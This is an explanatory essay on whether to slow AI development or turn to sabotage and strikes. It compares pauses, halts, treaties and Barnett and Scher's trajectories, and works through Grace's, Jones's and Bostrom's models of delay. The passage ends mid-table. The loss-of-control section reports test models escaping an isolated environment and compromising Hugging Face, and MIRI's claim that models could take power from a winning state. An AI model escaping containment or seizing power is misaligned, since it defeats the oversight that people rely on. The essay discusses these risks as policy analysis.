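# How decision-makers weigh slowing AI development against drastic responses such as sabotage

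## The possible responses and who can choose them

Slowing artificial intelligence (AI) development means deliberately making AI capabilities advance more slowly than they otherwise would. In 2023 an open letter, signed by Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among others, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, did not sign it. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* that by September 2026 Amodei was himself asking the industry to slow down, and that Altman and Musk backed him.

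Other people who fear advanced AI consider stronger measures. Some want a worldwide ban. Some strategists describe a world in which governments sabotage one another's AI projects, through cyberattacks or even by bombing data centres, so that none of them pulls ahead. There are many possible responses, but not every decision-maker can choose every one. A company, for example, can pause its own work but cannot sign a treaty.

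### Why some people want AI slowed

Most of the concern is about four dangers, which Barnett and Scher (2025) list in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*: loss of control, misuse, war and authoritarian lock-in. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies catastrophic risk from AI.

Loss of control is the least familiar of these. Developers train an AI model rather than write it line by line, and nobody can yet inspect the result well enough to know what goals the training has produced. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If such a system pursued goals its makers did not share, they might have no way to stop it. Small failures of containment have already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment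 and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face, one of several episodes listed in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). This is evidence that containment can fail, but it is far from showing that people are about to lose control permanently.

An example of misuse is a terrorist group using AI to make a biological weapon. The AI race could lead to war if one great power feared that another was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. If a government or company did gain such a lead, the rest of the world might have to live under its control permanently.

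Rapid AI development makes these problems worse because safety research and law take time. The main concern about speed is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models are used to build better models, which then build even better ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic says that nobody has reached that point and that it is not inevitable.

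Much of the disagreement over responses comes from disagreement about how likely disaster is, which no experiment settles. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a fixed probability and holds that careful developers and sensible rules can make the risks very small. Critics of the 2023 letter, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, thought the whole discussion distracted from harms that AI was already doing.

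### Slowdown, pause and halt

People use "slowdown", "pause" and "halt" loosely, which confuses arguments about them. A slowdown is any deliberate measure that makes capabilities advance more slowly, from a longer round of testing to a worldwide ban. A pause stops some defined piece of AI work, such as training models above a set size, for a fixed period. A halt is an open-ended stop to frontier development (work on the most capable models). It is lifted only when evidence shows that agreed conditions have been met, which may never happen.

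Amodei's September proposal was a slowdown and nothing more; he said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting model training. In November he added a waiting period, a set time during which a new model may not be used to develop more capable models. He suggested 60 to 90 days to begin with, which an agency could extend considerably, as the Turkish magazine Ekonomist reported in *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

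Even a very long pause differs from a halt if it has an intended end. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that chipmakers stop producing chips capable of training frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead, which run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that this pause might last ten years. Barnett and Scher want a halt that lasts until researchers have robust solutions to the safety problems, which they think could take decades.

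Few of these proposals would take away the AI that people already use. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and ChatGPT would still work as it does today. An exception is the proposal from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who wants the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. A cut that deep would presumably affect ordinary services too.

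### The responses side by side

The table below lists the responses from mild to drastic, as most people would probably rank them. Sabotage here means covert or overt action to disable or set back someone else's AI project without their consent.

| Response | Who can take it | Must others agree? | Lawful? | Reversible? | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Any developer or government, by default | No | Yes, within existing law | Partly; nobody can recall a model once it is public | A dangerous system arrives before anyone can control it |
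| Add safeguards (audits, shutdown ability) | Companies; legislatures for everyone | Only if the rules are to bind all | Yes | Yes | Tests miss the danger while development runs at full speed |
| Waiting periods, or caps on computing power for AI research | Companies; regulators for everyone | Only if the rules are to bind all | Yes | Yes | The time runs out before anyone has learnt enough |
| A company's own pause | Its leadership | No | Yes | Yes, but the lost lead may not return | Rivals overtake it and the frontier moves on anyway |
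| National moratorium | A national government or legislature | At home, yes; abroad, no | Yes, if properly enacted | Yes, by repeal | Development moves to other countries |
| Verified international slowdown or halt | Governments, above all the US and China | Yes, every major AI power | Yes, by treaty | Yes, on agreed terms | A signatory cheats in secret, or the controls outlive their purpose |
| Denying chips to rivals | Governments that control chip supply | Yes, other supplier countries | Usually, though trading partners may contest it | On paper; a rival's new chip industry stays | The rival builds its own supply and cooperation gets harder |
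| State sabotage | Governments with the means | No | Not where it happens; international law is disputed | Equipment, often; exposure and mistrust, no | Retaliation, and projects that go into hiding |
| Military strikes | Armed states | No | Only in self-defence or with UN Security Council authority | No | War, and a project rebuilt out of reach |
| Sabotage by private persons | An individual or small group | No | No, it is a crime | Injuries and public anger, no | People get hurt, work resumes, and opinion turns against slowing |

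The table's entries on law are rough. The UN Charter forbids force between states outside the two exceptions listed there, and self-defence fits poorly here because lawyers usually tie it to an attack that has begun or is about to begin. Bombing a data centre because it might one day produce a dangerous model would be preventive action, which means attacking when no enemy attack is imminent because the attacker expects to be weaker later. The law is less clear on covert damage that falls short of force, and states disagree about how far international law covers cyber operations of that kind.

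The words "moderate" and "drastic" each combine several of these columns. Properly speaking, a drastic response is one that uses force or covert damage and is hard to reverse. A global halt would be sweeping but not drastic. It would stop the most valuable work of some of the world's richest companies, perhaps for decades, but governments could adopt it openly by treaty and lift it the same way. A single covert operation that corrupts one training run is drastic, even though it might only delay the rival by a few weeks and hurt nobody, because the state that ordered it cannot withdraw it once the victim finds out and cannot control how the victim responds.

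Buterin's proposal shows that a very large response can still be reversible. Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"* describes a plan in which industrial AI hardware would carry a trusted chip and would keep running only with weekly signatures from major international bodies. If those bodies withheld their signatures, nearly all large-scale AI computing would stop, but it could restart once they signed again.

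Carrying on scores poorly on the same test, even though it seems the mildest response, because no later government can get a capable model back once a company has published it for anyone to download. The line between a halt and the use of force is also blurred. Any treaty has to settle what happens to a country that breaks it, and a halt that signatories enforced with air strikes on a holdout would belong several rows lower in the table.

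The table's consent column shows that the need for agreement is greatest for the options in the middle and disappears at both ends. Anthropic has said that a real pause would require several companies in several countries, the United States and China most of all, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026) reports that the company expects this to be difficult because AI training is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Someone who gives up on such an agreement can still do nothing or act alone, and acting alone includes the most dangerous options in the table.

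### Four trajectories

Governments will combine these measures, so Barnett and Scher compare whole paths that the world might take. They describe four and reject three.

Light-Touch is close to the present arrangement, in which governments leave the main decisions to the companies. Its benefits arrive quickly and it needs no new institutions. But Barnett and Scher expect companies to race one another, foreign states to steal their models, and developers to release very capable systems that terrorists can use. One answer, championed by Buterin, is "defensive acceleration", which means developing protective technologies faster than the threats develop. Barnett and Scher doubt this can work in every field, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. They also don't think Light-Touch can last, since governments will want control once AI matters enough to their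 security.

In the US National Project, the US government tightens security at American laboratories, restricts exports, automates AI research and tries to reach superintelligence first. It then uses its decisive strategic advantage to shut down competing projects. For this to work, the United States must keep its lead, avoid a war with China, which can foresee that outcome, and control a technology whose inner workings its own engineers do not understand. MIRI's researchers think the plan would fail on the last condition. In MIRI's *Summary* of the paper, published in April 2026, they argue that even if the United States won, it would eventually lose power to the models.

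In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, great powers keep AI weak by watching one another and threatening to wreck any project that goes too far. This is close to what Dan Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Barnett and Scher like that it slows development without much cooperation, but they doubt its stability. A state has to detect a dangerous project and disrupt it within the "breakout time", the time a rival needs to develop dangerous capabilities. That may be feasible while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but it might not be if training came to need much less hardware. Laboratories would also need enough security to keep out terrorists, but not so much that foreign spies couldn't get in. Even if two governments stopped fearing each other, they could still rush towards superintelligence for economic gain.

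The remaining response is Off Switch and Halt. The off switch is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for shutting down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. It includes monitoring of advanced chips, limits on publishing certain research, and agreed ways to check compliance. Countries could build it without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A disaster or a change of mind might then lead to a short pause, which would give governments time to arrange a long moratorium. Narrow AI for medicine and biology would probably continue. Barnett and Scher concede that the political will for a halt does not exist, so they ask for the off switch first.

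They rate each path against the four dangers:

| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These are the authors' judgements, not the output of a model, and the order below the top row depends on what a reader fears most. Threat of Sabotage should come second for a reader most worried about extinction through loss of control, and Light-Touch for one most worried about war between nuclear powers.

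Barnett and Scher also seem to rate the top row more leniently than the others. Its three Low ratings apply to a halt that holds. The chance that governments never agree to a halt, or that it collapses halfway, appears only in a separate list of drawbacks, as "difficult to implement". By contrast, they rate the sabotage regime High for war because it might break down. They do state their assumption that a halt is politically and technically feasible, but it is a large one, and without it there is no obvious reason to keep the ranking.

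Public figures disagree about which response to choose. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has made the best-known case for an American project to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and his colleagues think deterrence by sabotage can be made stable. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "We will only encourage superintelligence", as quoted by Common Dreams in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He was using the word as a new name for AI in general, but he clearly prefers few restraints. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, by contrast, have proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and, as MeriTalk reports, direct the government to seek international agreements to stop it elsewhere.

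Amodei, who heads one of the leading AI companies, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. Yet he also wants legislation, speed limits on recursive self-improvement and coordination with China on safety, while denying China advanced chips. His position doesn't quite match any of Barnett and Scher's four trajectories. They expect reality to be a mixture, but their table has no row for the kind of regulated slowdown he wants, one that never becomes a halt. He does write that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

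## Why slowing down is dismissed before it is compared

People dismiss many options before weighing them, because the options sound extreme or hopeless, or because nobody they respect mentions them. For years, even people who thought AI might kill everyone dismissed slowing it down in this way. Katja Grace, who works at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop, tried to explain why in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She was describing her own loose community of researchers and funders who try to prevent an AI catastrophe.

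She thought the first guess about slowing some AI research should be "probably", but she was ready to be wrong about any particular measure. Her main complaint was that people had rejected the whole category without much thought.

### Grace's diagnoses

Grace suggests that the phrase "slow down AI" makes people think of industrial sabotage or terrorism, so they understandably drop the idea as fast as they can. Otherwise, they picture an implausibly perfect global agreement. They rarely picture someone lobbying AI laboratories to agree on when to hold back a model.

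Most of the measures she lists are just as ordinary. People can decline to put their careers or money into advancing AI, and try to persuade researchers, funders and chipmakers to do the same. They can publicise the dangers or help worried researchers to organise. Funders can move money from building larger models to understanding existing ones. Laboratories can publish less of what helps their competitors, and agree in advance what they will do if a model shows a dangerous ability. Governments can restrict the supply of computing power. Journals could record who made a discovery first while keeping the details secret, as the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues arranged in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. Restricting computing power could start a serious dispute between states, but none of the measures requires violence.

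Grace also noticed a double standard about ambition. Her friends had spent about fifteen years trying to work out how to build a perfectly benevolent superintelligence. When that proved very hard, they still ruled out stopping the dangerous machines because they thought coordinating so many people was unrealistic. She says the field would not exist if they had been as easily discouraged about the technical problem. Her friends' position is partly defensible, because a dozen mathematicians can work on a technical problem without anyone's permission, while a slowdown depends on people who may refuse. This is a good reason for mathematicians to stick to mathematics, but it doesn't show that a slowdown is a bad idea for legislators or company heads.

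A third habit is to treat a temporary delay as no delay at all, and a rule that doesn't stop every dangerous project as worthless. Grace says this diagnosis may be unfair, but she quotes a clear example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, who wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Yudkowsky might reply that a year is worth little if nobody can solve the problem in that time. Grace thinks a year could be worth a lot, since politics and public opinion can shift quickly, as they did in February 2020 when Covid-19 spread. Others fear that a delay would create an overhang, a stock of unused computing power or knowledge that could make later progress abrupt.

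Another reason people dismiss slowing down is the belief that technology is inevitable. Grace quotes a careful version from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. Even if this is true, it leaves the timing open, and the timing can depend on surprisingly little. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but by Grace's account nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, though about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illness. She argues that if penicillin could go undeveloped for a decade despite such strong demand, economic pressure is weaker than people assume.

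Finally, she describes a near-taboo on campaigning to slow AI, which feels hostile because it means obstructing other people's work. People who love technology dislike sounding like Luddites, and some hope that advanced AI will arrive in time to save them from dying of old age. But the taboo can't have been complete. Four months before Grace's essay, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* that readers of his AI posts asked him about opposing the AI companies more than about anything else. Grace herself says that all five diagnoses rest on her impressions of conversations in one community.

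### Precedents for restraint

Grace argues that restraint is normal, and lists about ten fields in which she thinks safety or ethical concerns have held back something valuable. They include nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. She also says that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, despite 500,000 deaths a year worldwide. She offers these examples as guesses and doesn't estimate how much faster each field would otherwise have moved. The fields also differ considerably in what was at stake and how long the restraint lasted.

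The precedent AI researchers cite most is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments. The request had no legal force, but scientists seem to have respected it. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with precautions graded by risk. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding in 1976, then relaxed them as the fears faded. The moratorium lasted less than a year and covered only a few kinds of experiment. The technology later proved hugely valuable, and genetically engineered insulin was on sale by 1982, but in 1974 there was hardly any industry to resist a pause.

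Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and three decades later there is no credible evidence that anyone has cloned a person. Many countries ban human cloning, though no binding global treaty requires them to. This supports Grace's claim that countries can converge on caution without a central agreement. She makes the same point about editing the genes of human embryos, citing China's imprisonment of a scientist who used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies. She believes countries are giving up a competitive advantage by holding back. This is doubtful for cloning, because a cloned baby takes about twenty years to grow up and gives its country no obvious edge in the meantime.

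Nuclear power was worth far more, so restraint varied more between countries. In the United States, regulation, lawsuits, local opposition and rising costs almost ended new construction for decades after the 1970s. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. But France built enough reactors to supply most of its electricity, and China is building many now. Astral Codex Ten overstates the American case by listing nuclear power among the industries that regulation has "effectively stopped", since existing plants still produce nearly a fifth of the country's electricity. It is also hard to tell how much fear slowed construction, because cost alone would have prevented some of those reactors from being built.

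These precedents show that technologies have been slowed before. They are weaker evidence that rival powers would hold back from something that might give one of them a decisive strategic advantage. Restraint has lasted longest for cloning, where there was least to gain. Weapons are a closer parallel, and Grace includes nuclear and biological weapons, though she wonders whether they are simply not very useful. The record on biological weapons is discouraging, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly expanded its programme. Grace also lists only successes, so readers can't tell from her list how often attempts at restraint work.

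### Alexander's objections and the race

Grace was partly answering Alexander, who had asked in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* why people who fear AI don't treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. He ruled out anything violent or illegal because he thought it would make the movement lose all its support at once. He then gave three reasons for doubting even peaceful opposition.

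The first was the race to superintelligence. He argued that shaming AI companies would mostly hurt those susceptible to shame, which in 2022 he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that less careful companies would then take the lead. He asked readers whether they would rather OpenAI reached superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook in 2044, and then added China in 2048. He admitted that he had made up the dates and that a gap of thirty years might change the answer.

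Second, he thought an agreement with China sounded extremely hard to get. Third, he saw the AI companies as allies. They paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models, and most other AI researchers were neutral or friendly. If the safety movement attacked them, they might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

Before dismissing a slowdown, Alexander considered data-ownership rules, safety standards and regulation that would let only a few large companies do advanced research, provided they did it slowly. He also recalled complaining to AI policy specialists about how hard a deal with China would be. They asked whether it was harder than the technical problem of making superintelligence safe, and he conceded the point.

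Grace answers the race objection with some simple games. Two players each choose whether to build a dangerous technology. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. In the first game that is all that happens. In the second, any building destroys everything, so each player loses 10. In the third, building leads to destruction half the time and to the ordinary arms race otherwise. The average payoffs are as follows:

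| Chance that building destroys everything | Both refrain | Only one builds | Both build | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 each | Builder +9, other −10 | −1 each | Always build |
| 50% | 0 each | Builder −1, other −10 | −6 each | Do what the other does |
| 100% | 0 each | Builder −11, other −10 | −11 each | Never build |

Only the top row describes a true arms race. In the middle row, two players who trust each other will both refrain, and neither will have a reason to cheat. Grace concludes that it is far from obvious that the world is in an arms race.

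The best choice depends on the chance of destruction, *p*. If the other player refrains, building yields 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* − 1, or 9 − 20*p*, and refraining yields 0, so building is better as long as *p* is below 45 per cent. If the other player builds, building yields −1 − 10*p* and refraining yields −10, so building is better until *p* reaches 90 per cent. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. With her payoffs, someone who accepts that estimate should race.

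The result depends on the game's odd assumption that extinction is no worse than losing the race. If extinction were instead ten times as bad, a loss of 100 units, building while the other player refrains would yield 9 − 110*p*. Mutual restraint would then become stable once *p* was just over 8 per cent, which is within the range that researchers gave. The 90 per cent figure would stay the same, because one builder is enough to cause the disaster in this game, so a player who refrains alone gives up the prize and makes nobody safer. Grace's games therefore provide a decent argument for a mutual slowdown but a poor one for slowing down alone.

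She gets a different answer from a fuller model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed and some of its safety work also helps its rival. In one example, an unsafe AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and a side that works only on safety has no chance of winning. That side should still work only on safety, because half the benefit of its research reaches the rival, who is going to win. This result depends on the rival using the research, so a government that expects its rival to ignore safety research has much less reason to work only on safety.

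Grace points out that people coordinate all the time without treaties. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost everybody knows it's a bad idea, and nobody goes to work in Victorian dress, because it would look strange. If AI really is likely to kill the people who build it, good information might achieve much of what a treaty would, and stigma or similar laws in many countries could achieve more. However, the sand example works only if people agree about the danger, and disagreement about the danger is most of the problem with AI. Grace's observation about China is more useful. If only fear of China keeps America from slowing down, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down, and someone could point this out to China.

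She thinks the worry about offending allies is morally mistaken. AI researchers don't want to destroy the world, and many of them share the concern, so asking them for caution is hardly a betrayal. Companies might still retaliate, but that should be described as a practical risk. If the safety community really can't risk offending its friends, plenty of people outside it can speak up.

Alexander has since softened his view of the race with China. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in Astral Codex Ten in December 2025, he estimated that the safety rules then under discussion in America would add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training a model. America had about ten times China's computing power, so the rules would reduce its advantage from 10 times to roughly 9.8. Selling China advanced chips could cut it to about 2. But the rules he had in mind mostly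 require companies to test their models and publish their safety policies. A slowdown big enough to matter would reduce America's advantage far more, and his response to that concern is that most people who want a pause want China to pause too.

### How other options and other people shape the choice

Psychologists have studied two effects that could lead people to reject or choose a reasonable option for reasons unrelated to its merits. One is the compromise effect, in which people are more likely to choose an option when it falls in the middle of the range offered.

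Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, tested whether people choose a product more often when it is the middle option. The study used 372 students taking marketing courses at three American universities. They chose among products that differed in two respects, such as a television's price and picture quality. Different students saw different ranges, so the same product was in the middle for some and at the edge for others. On average, a product's share of the choices was about 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle. The difference was statistically significant in nine of eleven cases, though one of the nine met only a looser standard.

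In one of Simonson's tests, an extreme option affected students' choices of calculator battery even though they could not choose it. Another battery won 66 per cent of choices when the unavailable one made it look like the middle option, and 40 per cent when it didn't. Simonson attributed the effect to people picking whatever is easiest to justify when they are unsure what they want. In a pilot study with 147 students, the effect was stronger among those who expected to defend their choices in class, but the larger study did not confirm this.

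Hypothetical shopping by students is very different from decisions about national security. Herne (1999) found that such effects persist when people choose between gambles for real money, and *Decoy alternatives in policy choices* (1997) extended the idea from products to public policy. But nobody seems to have tested the compromise effect on AI policy. The closest study may be AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 survey that had 1,007 likely US voters choose between policies for advanced AI. They preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative. A proper test would offer one group standards and a slowdown, and another group those two plus something harsher, to see whether the harsher option made the slowdown more popular.

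The result of such a test isn't obvious. If the harshest option under discussion is a slowdown, the compromise effect should favour milder safeguards. If people are also discussing air strikes on data centres, a slowdown becomes the middle option and should gain support. Grace's first diagnosis implies the opposite, because she thinks that mentioning a slowdown already brings sabotage to mind and puts people off. Both could be true, since a listener who sees sabotage as a separate and worse option may warm to a slowdown, while one who sees sabotage as a typical way of slowing AI may reject both. Neither listener would have learnt anything about whether a slowdown would work.

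The other effect is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately doubt a norm but each believes that the others accept it. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller described a well-known case among Princeton undergraduates in 1993. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises three of their studies. In the first, 132 students rated how comfortable they and the average student were with drinking on campus, using an 11-point scale. In the second, 242 students also answered about their friends, and the order of the questions varied. In the third, 94 students answered questions about a ban on beer kegs. Each time, students thought their own views were further from the campus norm than other people's were. Those who felt furthest from the norm were also less inclined to act on their views and felt more alienated from the university.

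A norm of this kind can collapse quickly. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), a study of pluralistic ignorance among AI agents, reports that researchers have also found it in people's opinions on climate policy and gender norms, and that just telling people what others really think has rapidly changed their behaviour.

Something similar may have kept people quiet about slowing AI. Grace says that people tended to move towards her view once she discussed it with them, as one would expect if many had private doubts. But they may just have found her arguments persuasive, or been polite. To demonstrate pluralistic ignorance, a researcher would have to ask people both what they think and what they believe others think. There seems to be no such study of AI policy, and ordinary polls cover only what people think themselves. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports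 that 69.1 per cent of respondents to a 2023 US survey supported a pause on AI development after reading arguments in its favour. This suggests that any taboo existed among experts and insiders rather than the public, but it can't show whether the insiders misjudged one another's views.

### The diagnosis in 2026

The taboo has largely gone. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both say the industry should slow down, others can agree without fear of sounding like cranks. Most of the worry about offending the AI companies has gone too, at least for mild measures. Grace guessed in 2022 that convincing the ten most important laboratory leaders would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence. Her guess now looks too hopeful, because several of those leaders are convinced, or say they are, but still want laws and foreign cooperation before they slow down very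 much, as the race objection would predict.

People now aim their quick dismissals mostly at stronger measures, such as a pause. Amodei has called a pause both undesirable and "infeasible". People can weigh his reasons for the first objection. The second is closer to what Grace complained about, because it can end the discussion before anyone asks how much a partial or temporary pause might achieve, even though AI companies readily take on technical problems that nobody knows how to solve.

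Sabotage has become a respectable subject with its own theory, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). This makes it easier to distinguish a slowdown from sabotage. It also makes a slowdown look moderate by comparison, which may win it some support it hasn't earned.

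## What a delay is worth

Waiting to build a dangerous technology may let people learn to build it more safely, but it also postpones whatever good the technology does. In the meantime, people die of diseases it might have cured and stay exposed to other dangers. Economists and philosophers have weighed these effects with simple models. Nobody knows the right numbers to put into the models, so they can't determine how long to wait, but they help explain why thoughtful people give such different answers.

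### The break-even point

Suppose that building advanced AI today carries a chance p(0) of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value, and that building it after a delay of D years carries a chance p(D). Suppose also that each year of delay costs a fraction k of the value of success, because the benefits come later and other dangers continue. Delay then pays if

(1 − p(D)) × exp(−kD) > 1 − p(0)

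The right side is the chance of success today, and the left side is the chance of success after a delay, reduced by what is lost by waiting.

Every number in this example is an assumption. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent today and 17 per cent in a year. If k is 1 per cent, the left side is 0.83 × 0.990, or about 0.822, which is more than the 0.80 on the right, so the delay is worthwhile. If k is 5 per cent, the left side falls to about 0.790 and the delay is not worthwhile. The two sides are equal when k is about 3.7 per cent.

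A drastic act, such as wrecking a rival's project at the risk of starting a war, might achieve the same one-year delay. To account for the chance w that the act causes a disaster that destroys all the value, we multiply the left side by 1 − w. With k at 1 per cent, the act is worthwhile only if w is below about 2.6 per cent. Even if waiting lost no value, the limit would rise only to 3.6 per cent. If the disaster destroyed only half the value, the limit would roughly double.

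The starting risk matters much more. In each row below, a year's delay lowers the risk by three percentage points. All the risks are again assumed.

| Risk today | Risk after a year | Delay pays if k is below | A drastic act that buys the year pays if w is below (k = 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 17% | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 47% | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 87% | 26% | 22% |

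Someone who is almost sure of doom has little to lose, and so can justify on paper an act with a one-in-five chance of total disaster. The arithmetic is correct, but it depends entirely on the 90 per cent estimate of the risk. If the true risk today were 20 per cent, an act with a 22 per cent chance of disaster would do about eight times as much expected harm as the year's delay would do good.

Judging a long delay one year at a time can also be a mistake. Suppose the first year of work lowers the risk only from 20 to 19.5 per cent, but ten years would lower it to 5 per cent. With k at 1 per cent, the first year alone fails the test, but the ten-year plan passes easily. This matters because people who want a long slowdown often expect progress on safety to be slow at first.

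### Growth against extinction

The formula treats the value of success as given. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how much success would be worth and therefore how much risk people should accept to achieve it.

In Jones's first model, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction. Jones says he made up the risk figure. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times what that person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of a year's consumption, while the extra growth is worth 10 per cent, so society should start using the AI. As people get richer, they value their lives more highly compared with further consumption, and they should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten years'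 consumption. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, the loss would be 12 per cent from the beginning, and they should never start.

How soon people should stop using the AI depends on their risk aversion, which Jones represents by γ (gamma). The higher γ is, the faster the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. People should then use the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a total extinction risk of 4 per cent.

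Jones's second model has a single risk that people face at the moment they adopt the AI. He calculated the largest risk worth taking under four assumptions about what the AI would provide:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited wealth at once | Unlimited wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
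| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, unlimited wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1 per cent. In the model, an average American's wellbeing is then 6 units a year, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. Ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would eventually supply much of that extra unit anyway. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does, and people are trading a risk of death for a lower risk of death, so medical benefits justify far larger gambles than wealth does.

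This suggests that the promise of abundance is a weak argument for hurrying, at least for people who already live comfortably. Jones points out that poor people have more reason to gamble, since extra consumption is worth more to them. Cures are a much better argument, provided that only advanced AI can deliver them. If less capable AI could halve the death rate, the case for taking the larger risk would mostly disappear.

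Jones also tested what happens when society cares more about the distant future. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls, because there is more to lose. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent in the case of unlimited wealth with γ at 2, because every later generation lives longer too. Jones compared adopting AI now with never adopting it. A society that could wait ten years would lose only ten years of the better medicine, so the result doesn't count against a delay.

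Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. By 2025 he had written a separate paper on how much to spend on lowering it, which he listed in the slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Houlden (2024) extended the model in Jones's *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of pausing. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in his code, which had been finding local instead of global optima. The corrected results show that some pause is worthwhile in cases where the original code had missed it.

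### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models when to develop superintelligence, counting only the interests of people who are already alive. He compares the decision to that of a patient with serious heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. Going without surgery is also dangerous, just as people without superintelligence will all die eventually.

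He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to build it now or never, building it would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

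He then lets people wait. The risk falls by a fixed fraction each year as safety research advances, while ordinary deaths continue. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the risk falls. The best launch date is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p(0) × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if this comes out negative. Put another way, people should launch when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, that point is a risk of about 19 per cent. The model is close to the break-even formula with k at 2.5 per cent. These are some of the waits that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives:

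| Risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% of what remains | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
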